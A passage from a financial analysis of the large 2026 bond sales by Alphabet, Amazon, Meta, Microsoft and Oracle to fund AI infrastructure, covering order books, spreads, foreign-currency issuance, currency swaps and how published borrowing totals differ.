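One explanation is that Alphabet offered investors a better deal. Although Alphabet had a higher credit rating, the initial spread on its longest bond was 10 basis points wider than Amazon's, and the final spread was 5 basis points wider. An investor who had thought Amazon's bonds were roughly fairly priced in July could now earn slightly more by lending to a stronger company.

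Alphabet doesn't seem to have offered a larger concession over its own older bonds than Amazon did, though. Bank of America put Amazon's final concession at 18 to 21 basis points on its longest bonds. Amazon's banks had cut the spread by 20 points, so the opening concession was about 40, the same as the largest figure Yicai gives for Alphabet. But in the meantime, July's selling had made hyperscaler bonds in general cheaper, and the lower prices probably attracted buyers who had stayed away from Amazon's.

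Timing helped Alphabet in other ways. Amazon had come to market right after Nvidia and SpaceX, and before reporting its second-quarter results. Alphabet had already reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow and a bigger budget, so buyers could take this bad news into account when deciding what spread to accept.

Many funds probably also had more room for Alphabet's bonds than for Amazon's. From November 2025 until the summer, Alphabet had sold $37.5 billion of dollar bonds in two large sales, while Amazon had sold $52 billion in two. Alphabet had borrowed more in total since the start of 2025 than any other AI-related borrower, over $114 billion by Dina's count, but much of that was in other currencies. A dollar fund near its limit on Amazon bonds could therefore still have had room for Alphabet's.

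Reassurance about future bond sales is a weaker explanation for the demand for Alphabet's bonds. Amazon drew fewer orders even though it had told its underwriters that it didn't plan to borrow again in 2026, which was more restrictive than Alphabet's two sales a year.

Alphabet's peak orders, at 4.6 times the size of the sale, may overstate demand. Investors withdrew about a third of their orders for Amazon's bonds between the peak and the end. If they withdrew the same share of Alphabet's, its final order book was about $76 billion, or three times the sale. That would still be well above Amazon's 1.6 times.

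The remaining orders may still be larger than what investors want, especially in a popular sale. Suppose investors want a total of $25 billion of bonds, but each expects to receive only a quarter of what they order. They each order four times what they want, so the orders total $100 billion. The banks then fill a quarter of each order, which gives investors the amount they wanted and confirms their expectation. If they had expected to receive half, the orders would have totaled $50 billion for the same real demand.

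A difference in investors' enthusiasm can therefore look like a much larger difference in demand. Alphabet's sale was very likely more popular than Amazon's, since it had several advantages, but investors probably did not want nearly twice as much of it.

A large order book is also poor evidence of cheap borrowing, because almost any solid company could attract $100 billion of orders by offering enough extra yield. In February, Alphabet drew more than $100 billion of orders for $20 billion of bonds, paying a spread of 95 basis points on its 40-year bonds, the longest in the sale. In August it drew $115 billion, but investors wanted a spread of 130 basis points to lend for 40 years, over a third more.

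The cut from the opening spread is not a much better guide, because banks can start with a wide spread to leave room for a cut. Comparing the final spread with those on the company's existing bonds is more informative. By that measure, Alphabet's borrowing cost was acceptable but not low.

### Forty-year debt and six-year servers

The common objection to long-term bonds is that they last longer than the servers they help pay for, which companies write off over about six years. The objection applies most strongly to the $2.5 billion of Alphabet's bonds that mature in 2066.

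The maturities in the August sale as a whole fit the useful lives of the assets better than the longest tranche does. If Alphabet had split the $25 billion in the same way as its budget, it would have spent $15 billion on servers and $10 billion on data centres and networking equipment. Bonds due by 2031 come to $8 billion, and those due in 2046 or later come to exactly $10 billion. The remaining $7 billion is due in 2033 and 2036, after the servers would be gone, so the mismatch is mostly one to four years.

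The objection looks even weaker given Alphabet's whole budget. Alphabet sold $17.25 billion of dollar bonds due in 2046 or later in its two 2026 sales. About 40% of its spending for the year, or roughly $80 billion, goes on things other than servers. Some of that is networking equipment, which also wears out quickly, but land, buildings and power connections can last for decades. Alphabet has also bought Intersect, a renewable energy developer, for $5.9 billion, of which $5.1 billion was for property and equipment, according to SEC API. Alphabet therefore has plenty of long-lived assets to match the long bonds, while it pays for the servers out of operating cash.

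That matching is only a way of thinking about it, since Alphabet pools its money and will repay the bonds out of everything it earns. Alphabet may also use some of the August money to repay older debt.

If Alphabet spent the whole $2.5 billion from its 2066 bonds on servers that last six years, interest would be $162.5 million a year. Alphabet would also have to set aside about $354 million a year to recover the $2.5 billion by the time the servers wear out, assuming the savings earn 6.5%. The servers would therefore need to bring in about $516 million a year after running costs.

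If they do, the length of the bond hardly matters, because Alphabet has its $2.5 billion back in 2032 and can buy new machines with it. If they don't, Alphabet has lost money, as it would have with a six-year bond, which would just have forced it to find the cash sooner.

For a borrower, financing short-lived assets with long-term debt is safer than financing investments that pay off slowly with short-term debt, which is dangerous because lenders may refuse to renew it. Alphabet pays more interest for that safety. Its 40-year coupon is 1.625 percentage points higher than its five-year coupon, a difference of about $41 million a year on $2.5 billion.

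The objection makes more sense from the lender's side. An investor who lends to Alphabet for five years can reassess the company in 2031 and decide whether to lend again. The buyer of a 2066 bond has to trust that a company founded in 1998 will be able to repay it in 40 years, and can get out earlier only by selling the bond at the market price.

The argument that Alphabet's whole cash flow backs the debt is very strong when judged by the debt's size. The face value of Alphabet's long-term debt was $126.1 billion after the August sale, according to SEC API. Operations produced $185.7 billion in cash over the twelve months to June, so about eight months of that cash would repay all of that debt.

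In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo, which left none of that cash for repaying debt. Alphabet could free up cash by building less, but its purchase commitments limit how quickly it could do that.

Alphabet also has to replace its servers over time. If it spends 60% of a $200 billion budget on servers, the 2026 purchases alone will add about $20 billion a year to depreciation. Depreciation on all its property and equipment was only $25.2 billion in the twelve months to June. SEC API's analysis treats the useful life and utilization of the new equipment as the most important unknown in valuing the company.

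The main risk for holders of the long bonds is that Alphabet won't earn enough from the old servers to pay for their replacements, and will borrow again each time. In an extreme case, it would sell another $2.5 billion of 40-year bonds every six years to replace its servers. By 2062 it would owe $17.5 billion for seven generations of servers, only one of them still running, and at 6.5% the interest would be $1.1 billion a year. Alphabet is far from that point. Even in the third quarter, its operations brought in enough cash to cover about four-fifths of its capital spending.

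## The two companies' bonds in Canadian dollars, sterling and euros

By early December 2026, Alphabet had sold bonds in nine currencies that year and Amazon in five. These are the sales outside the US dollar, converted at the exchange rates of the time:

| Month | Company | Amount | $ billion | Tranches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Alphabet | £5.5 billion and CHF 3.055 billion | almost 12 together | 5 and 5 |
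| March | Amazon | €14.5 billion | 16.9 | 8 |
| May | Amazon | Swiss francs | about 3 | |
| May | Alphabet | €9 billion | 10.5 | 6 |
| May | Alphabet | C$8.5 billion | 6.2 | 4 |
| May | Alphabet | ¥576.5 billion | about 3.5 | 7 |
| June | Amazon | C$14 billion | 10.0 | 5 |
| August | Alphabet | A$5.5 billion | 3.7 | 6 |
| September | Amazon | £4.25 billion | 5.8 | 4 |
| November | Alphabet | €6 billion | 6.7 | 7 |
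| November | Alphabet | HK$16 billion | 2.0 | 3 |
| November | Alphabet | S$2.28 billion | 1.8 | 4 |
| November | Alphabet | C$6 billion | 4.2 | 4 |

Two of the dollar figures are estimates, made by subtracting each company's other sales from a reported total. For Alphabet's yen bonds, the total is the $35.8 billion of foreign-currency notes that EconoTimes reports from the company's filing for the first nine months. For Amazon's Swiss franc bonds, it is the $92 billion that Fortune counts in company borrowing from January to July.

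### Why a US company borrows abroad

Alphabet and Amazon sell bonds in these currencies mainly to find new buyers. A British insurer that owes pensions in pounds mostly wants bonds that pay in pounds, and until February 2026 no hyperscaler had sold any. Such investors had plenty of room under their limits on lending to one company, while many dollar funds were approaching theirs.

Borrowing abroad also puts less strain on a company's dollar bonds. Karl Schamotta, chief market strategist at the payments company Corpay, said in May that the dollar market was becoming crowded and that investors around the world wanted exposure to American AI, according to Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet Returns to Euro Debt Market for Latest AI Megabond Deal* (2026). But borrowing abroad only partly relieves the strain, because large fund managers buy in several currencies and an investor who thinks Alphabet is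 borrowing too much will have the same concern about its euro bonds.

A third reason is that both companies earn money abroad. Alphabet's May euro bonds cost it about €351 million a year in interest. European advertisers pay Google in euros, so Alphabet can cover the interest without buying euros. If the euro rises, the interest costs more in dollars, but the advertising revenue is worth more too.

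### Turning francs into dollars

A lower interest rate alone is not a good reason to borrow in a foreign currency. In one week of February, Alphabet sold notes due in 2036 with a coupon of 4.8% in dollars and 1.2525% in Swiss francs, according to Cleary Gottlieb publications including *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). The franc coupon was about 3.5 percentage points lower, but if Alphabet just changed the francs into dollars, it would still owe francs in 2036. If the franc rose 3.5% a year against the dollar until then, the two loans would cost about the same. If it rose faster, the franc loan would cost more.

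A currency swap removes that gamble. It is a contract with a bank to exchange payments in one currency for payments in another. Suppose Alphabet borrows CHF 100 million when a franc costs $1.30, and a bank offers a ten-year swap at a dollar rate of 4.7%. (Both the exchange rate and the swap rate are only illustrations.)

| | With bondholders | With the bank | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Receives CHF 100 million | Pays CHF 100 million, receives $130 million | Receives $130 million |
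| Each year | Pays CHF 1.25 million | Receives CHF 1.25 million, pays $6.1 million | Pays $6.1 million |
| 2036 | Pays CHF 100 million | Receives CHF 100 million, pays $130 million | Pays $130 million |

The francs cancel out, so Alphabet has in effect borrowed $130 million at 4.7%. The exchange rate in 2036 matters only if the bank fails before then.

The bank charges 4.7% rather than 1.25% because it is exchanging dollars, which could earn about 4% in Treasuries, for francs, which earn very little. If it charged 1.25%, Alphabet could put the dollars in Treasuries and keep the difference at almost no risk. The swap therefore eliminates nearly all of the apparent saving.

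The remaining gap, between 4.7% and the 4.8% Alphabet pays on its dollar notes, comes to $130,000 a year on $130 million. Such a gap can exist if Swiss investors ask for less extra yield over Swiss interest rates than American investors do over American rates. It can also go the other way, making borrowing in dollars cheaper.

Underwriters kept about C$30 million, or 0.5%, of Alphabet's C$6 billion bond sale in November, based on figures in BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). A 0.5% fee adds about 6 basis points a year to the cost of a ten-year bond. Underwriters also charge fees on US dollar bonds, so only the difference in fees matters when comparing the cost of borrowing in each currency.

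A company should therefore compare the swapped rate plus fees with the rate on additional dollar bonds, including any increase those bonds would cause in the rate on the rest of the dollar sale. Say a company wants $35 billion, and selling all of it in dollars would widen the spread on the whole amount by 5 basis points compared with selling $25 billion, adding $17.5 million a year in interest. Selling the last $10 billion in euros would then be cheaper overall, even at a higher rate, as long as the euro bonds, after swapping, cost less than 17.5 basis points more than the smaller dollar sale.

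### Records from February to June

Alphabet's sterling and franc bond sales in February were the largest ever by a company in those markets, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026). The sterling sale included £1 billion of 100-year bonds, the first from a technology company since the dot-com boom.

Alphabet's 100-year bonds pay 6.125%, only a quarter of a percentage point more than the bonds maturing in 2058 that it sold at the same time. Nearly all of the 100-year bonds' value is in the interest, because £1 billion repaid in 2126 is worth about £2.6 million today when discounted at 6.125% a year. Buyers are therefore relying on Alphabet to keep paying for several decades and on inflation not to erode the value of those payments.

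Amazon followed in March with a €14.5 billion bond sale, the largest ever by a company in euros. With the $37 billion it sold in dollars the day before, it raised $53.8 billion and broke a record that the phone company Verizon had held since 2013, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). IFR adds that Amazon was borrowing to buy a stake in OpenAI as well as to build data centres. The Japanese bank MUFG says in *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026) that selling in a second currency widened demand and gave Amazon some protection from a volatile dollar during the war in the Middle East. GlobalCapital's *Amazon delivers record breaking euro bond debut* (2026) reports that Amazon paid somewhat more than Alphabet to borrow in euros, which fits Amazon's lower credit rating.

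In May, Alphabet sold €9 billion of bonds, its largest euro sale, in six tranches due between 2030 and 2063. Orders passed €18.3 billion, about twice the amount on offer. The average new-issue concession was 8.8 basis points, according to Treasury & Risk, up from 7.8 on its previous euro sale. The concession costs Alphabet about €8 million a year, so the increase hardly matters. Spreads were also wider than in November 2025 at the same maturities. Ian Horn, a portfolio manager at the credit investor Muzinich, said the extra yield came from worries about the supply of bonds and didn't necessarily reflect the companies' finances. He thought a fund with room to buy could earn more without lending to riskier companies.

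On the same day, Alphabet launched its first bonds in Canadian dollars and drew nearly C$20 billion of orders for C$8.5 billion of bonds. The sale was the largest in Canadian history for both corporate bonds and maple bonds, the name for foreign companies' bonds in Canadian dollars, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Alphabet closes inaugural $8.5 billion maple bond offering* (2026).

On 8 June, about five weeks after Alphabet set the record for the largest corporate bond sale in Canadian dollars, Amazon broke it by selling C$14 billion of bonds in five tranches of three to 30 years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*). Amazon's sale was 65% larger than Alphabet's, and together the two sales raised C$22.5 billion.

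Two of Alphabet's filings about its May bond sales give totals that don't match the sum of the tranches. The text of its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) puts the Canadian total at C$9.5 billion, but the four tranches it lists add up to C$8.5 billion, the figure also given in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026). A *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026) filed ten days later gives a total of ¥576.9 billion for Alphabet's first yen bonds, but their tranches add up to ¥576.5 billion.

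Alphabet's tranches differ a lot by currency. In sterling, 41% of what it sold in February matures in 2058 or later. In yen, 58% matures by 2031 and only about 6% runs for 30 years or more. In Australian dollars, 41% of the August sale pays a floating rate, based on the tranches Cleary Gottlieb lists. Alphabet probably sold each market the kind of bond that investors there like to buy, rather than wanting long debt in February and short debt in May.

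### Amazon's shrinking sterling order book

Amazon sold its first sterling bonds on 9 September. It planned to raise £4 billion in four equal tranches, according to Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026), then added £250 million to the shortest tranche. KSL's *Amazon will raise $5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale* gives the final terms. The last column of the table below shows the spreads on the nearest tranches of Amazon's July dollar sale.

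| Maturity | Amount (£ billion) | Spread over UK government bonds (basis points) | Dollar spread in July (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.25 | 53 | 40 (3 years) |
| 6 years | 1.0 | 75 | 55 (5 years), 70 (7 years) |
| 12 years | 1.0 | 90 | 80 (10 years) |
| 19 years | 1.0 | 93 | 100 (20 years) |

These spreads don't show which currency was cheaper to borrow in, because UK government bonds and Treasuries are different benchmarks and the sales were two months apart. A treasurer would have to swap the sterling payments into dollars to find out. Investors asked for only 3 basis points more to lend in sterling for 19 years than for 12. That suggests strong demand for long sterling bonds, probably from insurers and pension funds, and this demand may also be why Alphabet sold its 100-year bond in pounds.

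Orders reached about £12 billion, then fell to just over £10.65 billion after the banks cut the spreads, according to Euronext's *Amazon will raise $5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale* (2026). Investors often set a minimum spread on their orders. A fund that can earn a spread of 100 basis points on a water company's bond might order Amazon's 19-year bond at 105 and cancel if the banks cut the spread below 100. A fund tracking an index may keep its order at almost any spread, because it aims to hold whatever the index holds.

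Losing £1.35 billion of orders was worthwhile for Amazon because it still had £6.4 billion more than it could use, and each basis point the banks took off saved it £425,000 a year in interest. But if banks cut so far that orders barely cover the sale, few investors are left to buy when trading starts, and the bonds' price drops.

The sterling order book fell 11% in September, and Amazon ended with orders for 2.5 times the amount it was selling. In July, its dollar order book had fallen by a third in the same way, to 1.6 times the amount on sale. This gives some support to the idea that new markets bring new buyers, since sterling funds had never been able to buy an Amazon bond in their own currency. But the September sale was also less than a quarter of the size of the July one.

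Demand for Amazon's sterling debut was notably lower than for Alphabet's in February, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN)’s Debut Sterling Bond Sale Prices Bigger, But Demand Cools* (2026), although Alphabet was selling £1.25 billion more. Alphabet had the advantages of a higher rating and of selling first, before the summer's run of technology bonds had tested investors' patience.

Amazon's borrowing also cost more. Its yields ran from about 5.2% on the three-year bonds to 6.7% on the 19-year ones, while Alphabet's bonds due in 2029 carry a coupon of 4.125%. Higher UK government yields probably explain most of the difference. Amazon's three-year yield included a spread of 53 basis points over the UK government's, so the government itself was paying about 4.7% to borrow for three years, over half a point more than Alphabet had paid in February. Higher government yields therefore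 account for at least half of the difference between the two companies' three-year rates.

### Alphabet's November sales

Alphabet returned to the euro market on 2 November in much worse conditions. *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a fall in Alphabet's shares the previous Thursday had wiped out around $500 billion of market value, and that the shares had lost almost 19% over October. Alphabet was seeking €6 billion ($6.7 billion), not the $6 billion in the headline. Free Press Journal's *Google Parent Alphabet Eyes Up To $3 Billion Bond Sale* confirmed a week later that it had raised the €6 billion.

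The sale had seven tranches of two to 19 years, one of them with a floating rate. Orders passed €17.1 billion, or 2.9 times the amount on offer, compared with about two times in May. Most of the demand was for the longest tranche, according to 东方财富网's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026). Alphabet looked set to pay wider spreads than in May on all seven tranches. Even so, total orders were slightly smaller than in May, so the higher ratio mostly reflects a smaller sale.

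Buying euro bonds did not spare investors the trouble seen in the dollar market. Spreads on Alphabet's older euro bonds had widened by as much as 0.6 percentage points since the bonds began trading. A widening that large would lower the price of the bond due in 2063 by about 9.5% if other interest rates stayed the same.

Alphabet's dollar bonds had also fallen in price. Kitson reports that its 4.1% notes due in 2031 traded at 95.43 cents on the dollar that Monday, which works out to a yield of about 5.3%. In August, Alphabet had sold new notes, also due in 2031, with a 4.875% coupon. A large dollar sale in November would therefore have been expensive for Alphabet and broken its plan to sell dollar bonds only twice a year.

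The euro had fallen against the dollar by November, so the euro bonds Alphabet sold in May, then worth $10.5 billion, were worth about $10.05 billion. If Alphabet had not swapped that debt into dollars, it owed about $450 million less in dollar terms, although its euro revenue was also worth less. A swap would have protected it against a loss but also eliminated that gain.

Ten days later, on 12 November, Alphabet sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. It raised almost $4 billion, after Free Press Journal had reported that it was considering up to $3 billion. According to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026), early orders of about $5 billion included some from the banks arranging the deals. That makes them a poor guide to outside demand. Orders later passed HK$32.5 billion (2.0 times the amount sold) and S$4 billion (1.8 times).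 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)首次发行港元及新加坡元债券 筹资近40亿美元拓宽AI融资渠道* (2026) reports that the banks cut the spreads by 25 to 30 basis points on the Hong Kong dollar bonds and by 20 to 25 on the Singapore dollar bonds.

Alphabet's ten-year bonds, priced on the same day, yielded 5.2% in Hong Kong dollars and 3.4% in Singapore dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar, so its interest rates stay close to American ones, while Singapore's were much lower. As with the Swiss francs, a swap into US dollars would remove most of that gap.

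Alphabet then went back to Canada on 19 November for C$6 billion, about 30% less than in May.

### How much they borrowed outside the dollar

In the first nine months of 2026, 44% of Alphabet's bond borrowing was in currencies other than the US dollar. Its November bond sales, none of which were in US dollars, raised that share above half. The figures below are in billions of US dollars and run to early December.

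| | In dollars | In other currencies | Share outside the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 45.0 | 50.5 | 53% |
| Amazon | 62.0 | 35.8 | 37% |
| Amazon, with its convertible notes | 75.0 | 35.8 | 32% |

The last row adds the $13 billion of notes exchangeable for shares that Amazon priced on 1 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. These notes are debt, but they appeal to different investors, so the 37% is the better comparison with Alphabet.

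These shares show where the buyers were but don't measure the companies' currency risk, which depends on how much of the debt they swapped into dollars and how much foreign revenue they have to pay it with. They also help explain how Alphabet could offer to limit itself to two dollar sales a year. Under that limit, raising the same $95.5 billion in dollars alone would have required almost $48 billion per sale, nearly twice the size of the August sale.

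## The year's other large AI bond sales and what the totals count

Meta sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in April 2026, and orders peaked at $96 billion. On 3 November it sold another $15 billion in five tranches, and orders peaked at $58 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债* (2026). Demand relative to the amount on offer looked almost the same, with peak orders at 3.8 times the April sale and 3.9 times the November sale.

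Meta had to pay much more to get those orders, though. Its longest November bond, due in 2056, pays 2.2 percentage points over Treasuries, nearly 0.9 points more than in April. That adds almost $9 million a year in interest for each $1 billion borrowed. The wider spread also suggests that April's buyers did badly, since a 30-year bond loses about 11% of its price if its spread widens by 0.9 points and Treasury yields stay the same.

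### Why Meta pays more than Alphabet

On 30 October, four days before the dollar sale, S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, which means S&P sees at least a one-in-three chance of a downgrade, usually within two years. Meta's rating is still AA-, three steps below the top, and would have to fall seven steps to lose investment grade.

Meta had just reported negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion for the third quarter. This was its first cash burn in more than a decade, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). The deficit is small for a company of Meta's size, so S&P is probably more worried about the company's planned spending. Meta plans capital spending of $135–145 billion in 2026 and expects to keep investing heavily after that.

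Moody's is less worried and rates Meta Aa3, the equivalent of AA-, with a stable outlook. It expects Meta to keep more cash than debt, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). Meta's plan to sell up to $97.5 billion of new shares would help, because it would bring in cash that Meta never has to repay.

The day after the dollar sale, Meta sold its first euro bonds, €9 billion in six tranches due between 2031 and 2065. Alphabet had sold euro bonds two days earlier, which allows a close comparison. Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, gives most of these figures:

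| | Meta, 4 November | Alphabet, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (€ billion) | 9 | 6 |
| Orders divided by amount | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Yield, bonds due 2038 and 2039 | 5.426% | 4.894% |
| Spread, bonds due 2044 and 2045 (basis points) | 263 | 185 |
| S&P rating and outlook | AA-, negative | AA+, stable |
| Moody's rating and outlook | Aa3, stable | Aa2, stable |
| Free cash flow, third quarter ($ billion) | −2.1 | −9.1 |

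The spreads here are measured over mid-swaps, a standard benchmark for euro interest rates. Where the two companies' bonds have matching maturities, Meta's yields were 0.27 to 0.77 percentage points higher. On €9 billion, that difference adds between €24 million and €69 million in interest a year.

Ratings explain some of the gap, since S&P rates Alphabet two steps higher than Meta and Moody's one step higher. The latest cash flow figures don't help explain it, because Alphabet's deficit was over four times Meta's. Lenders may care more about how each company will earn the money to repay them. Alphabet rents out much of its computing capacity, and Google Cloud took in $31 billion in the third quarter. Meta has no cloud business of that size, so it has to recover the cost of its data centres mainly by improving its advertising.

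Meta also raised about $25.1 billion through dollar and euro bond sales, adding 30% to its debt in two days. Ehsan mentions that Meta was also new to the euro market, but this probably helped it because European funds had plenty of room to buy its bonds.

Meta's spreads were 1.39 to 1.50 times Alphabet's at every matched maturity, so the gap between them grows on longer bonds mostly because both companies' spreads do. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence for Ehsan's conclusion that lenders charge most for the years when AI returns are hardest to forecast.

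Meta's €53 billion of orders beat the previous record for a corporate bond sale in Europe, the €31 billion that the brewer AB InBev drew in 2016. Alphabet, the stronger borrower, drew about €17 billion. Investors were clearly willing to lend to Meta, but at wider spreads than Alphabet's. The orders still helped the banks cut the spread by about 37 basis points on both the shortest and the longest of the six tranches. A cut of that size on all six would save Meta €33 million a year. Strong demand may also have let Meta borrow more than the $20 billion it had planned to raise from the two sales combined.

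### Microsoft's cheap debt and Oracle's expensive debt

Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in ten tranches on 29 October, its first bond sale since 2017. *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reports that orders reached $115 billion, the same as for Alphabet's $25 billion sale in August. But Microsoft's 40-year bonds paid a spread of 105 basis points, compared with 130 for Alphabet's.

Microsoft and the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson are the only companies with the top rating from both S&P and Moody's. Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K Investment Management, told Bloomberg that he had expected strong demand because long AAA bonds are rare and these yielded more than 6%. Microsoft still expects positive free cash flow in its fiscal year to June 2027, while Azhar reports that the other hyperscalers have all started burning cash. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had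 told investors the day before that the company would raise money when the terms were attractive.

Even Microsoft had to pay a premium over its existing debt, though. Its banks first offered the 40-year bond at a spread of up to 135 basis points, about where comparable Alphabet and Amazon bonds were trading, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Microsoft already had a bond due in 2057, which traded that week at 74 basis points over Treasuries. It sold its new 2056 bonds at 95, according to Atkins's *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (2026). That 21-point premium is about what Bank of America estimated Amazon paid on its longest bonds in July. The comparison is imperfect because the older Microsoft bond has a much lower coupon and trades well below face value.

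Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, borrowed on far worse terms. On 2 November it priced $10 billion of new shares and $10 billion of bonds. The bonds' coupons run from 7% on notes due in 2029 to 8.65% on notes due in 2046, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). The coupons average 7.8%, which comes to $777 million in interest a year.

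Microsoft, Meta and Oracle all sold notes due in 2031 within a week, and some Alphabet notes due that year were already trading. The last column assumes that the five-year Treasury yield stayed at 4.75%, the level implied by Microsoft's terms.

| | Interest on notes due 2031 | Approximate spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 29 October | 5.20% | 45 |
| Alphabet, older notes, 2 November | about 5.3% | 55 |
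| Meta, 3 November | 5.85% | 110 |
| Oracle, 2 November | 7.45% | 270 |

Prices for credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower failing to pay, follow a similar pattern. InternetUA reports that insuring Meta's debt cost 116 basis points a year, while insuring Oracle's cost about 275. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt would therefore cost about $275,000 a year.

Oracle already owes $125 billion and its cash reserves shrink every quarter, according to The Straits Times. It raised $10 billion by selling shares at $116, which was 11.2% below the previous Friday's close. At the closing price, it could have sold about 9.7 million fewer shares to raise that amount.

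Like Amazon and Alphabet, Oracle tried to reassure investors by promising to limit its fundraising. On 28 October it said it would raise no more than $20 billion of new money from capital markets through its 2030 fiscal year, not counting refinancing. Five days later it priced sales that used up the whole amount. If Oracle keeps its word, its bondholders won't see it sell more debt, except to refinance, for more than three years. That is a much stronger commitment than Alphabet's limit of two sales a year.

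The limit doesn't cover the equipment Oracle expects suppliers to finance, or the hardware or advance payments it expects from customers. Oracle said on 20 November that its contract to supply computing to OpenAI was now fully funded, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), and vendor financing is part of that plan. Oracle has to repay its suppliers much as it repays bondholders, but counts of bond sales don't include this debt.

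### Why the totals disagree

Ten of the 21 largest investment-grade bond sales ever took place in 2026, Atkins reports. Eight of those ten were $25 billion sales by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and the business software company Salesforce. Published totals for the year's AI borrowing range from $132 billion to more than $680 billion, depending on which companies and kinds of debt they include.

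In July, 许 gave a total of $244 billion, up from $108 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in 2024. In August, *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) gave a total of $194 billion. The August total is $50 billion lower because it leaves out two companies that 许 included, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had sold $25 billion each.

Several other counts cover the five main hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* gives one from the fund manager Vanguard, and 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026) gives one from the Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities. Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* refers only to major US technology companies. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026) also includes data-centre developers. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*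 collects the broadest estimates, including one from the US Federal Reserve.

| Total ($ billion) | Period in 2026 | Companies | Instruments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 244 | To early July | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX | Bonds worldwide | 许 |
| 132 | To 31 July | Five hyperscalers | Bonds in the US market | Chief Investment Officer |
| 194 | To early August | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Bonds | Prior |
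| 223 | To early September | Major US technology companies | Bonds | Free Press Journal |
| About 500 | January to September | Technology sector | Borrowing of unspecified kinds | The Straits Times |
| 228.8 | To 8 October | Five hyperscalers | Bonds | 金融界 |
| Over 680 | To October | Companies tied to advanced computing | Public bonds and some private ones | EconoTimes |
| Almost 368 | To late October | Hyperscalers and data-centre developers | Bonds | 金融界 |
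| 182 | To 30 October | Five hyperscalers | Senior notes in the US market | Atkins |
| 296 | To early November | Five hyperscalers | Bonds | EconoTimes |
| 599 | To late November | AI-related borrowers | Debt, including riskier bonds | EconoTimes |

The hyperscaler counts agree almost perfectly once the individual sales are added up in order. By early July, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had sold $132 billion in dollars. Alphabet and Amazon had also sold about $62 billion in other currencies. In billions of dollars:

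| By | Sales added | Running total | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Four companies' sales before Alphabet's August bonds | 194 | 194 |
| Early September | Alphabet: 25 in US dollars, 3.7 in Australian dollars | 223 | 223 |
| 8 October | Amazon: 5.8 in sterling | 229 | 228.8 |
| 4 November | Microsoft: 25. Oracle: 10. Meta: 25.1. Alphabet: 6.7 in euros | 295 | 296 |

EconoTimes puts the five companies' borrowing at between $228 billion and $296 billion. The two figures look like the same count taken about four weeks apart, before and after a very busy week, rather than differing estimates. Alphabet's three other sales in November bring the total to about $303 billion by early December, excluding Amazon's convertible notes.

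Atkins's total of $182 billion at the end of October is lower than Tianfeng's from three weeks earlier, even though Microsoft borrowed $25 billion in between, because Atkins counts only the US market. His total matches Vanguard's $132 billion for July plus the $25 billion of bonds that Alphabet and Microsoft each sold afterwards.

Alphabet and Amazon account for 59% of Atkins's $182 billion total, with sales of $45 billion and $62 billion respectively. Their share of the $296 billion in worldwide bond sales was slightly higher, at about 63%, because they sold much more in foreign currencies than the other three companies. Dividing their worldwide sales by the US total for the same date would wrongly put their share at 98%.

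### The $500 billion figure

The Straits Times' figure of about $500 billion, from the news agency AFP, covers nine months of 2026. The automatic summary above the article wrongly describes it as borrowing since 2024, as do other summaries. InternetUA reports that leading technology companies have borrowed $387 billion since the start of 2025. That total matches the $108 billion that 许 reports for 2025 plus the same six companies' bond sales in 2026 before November.

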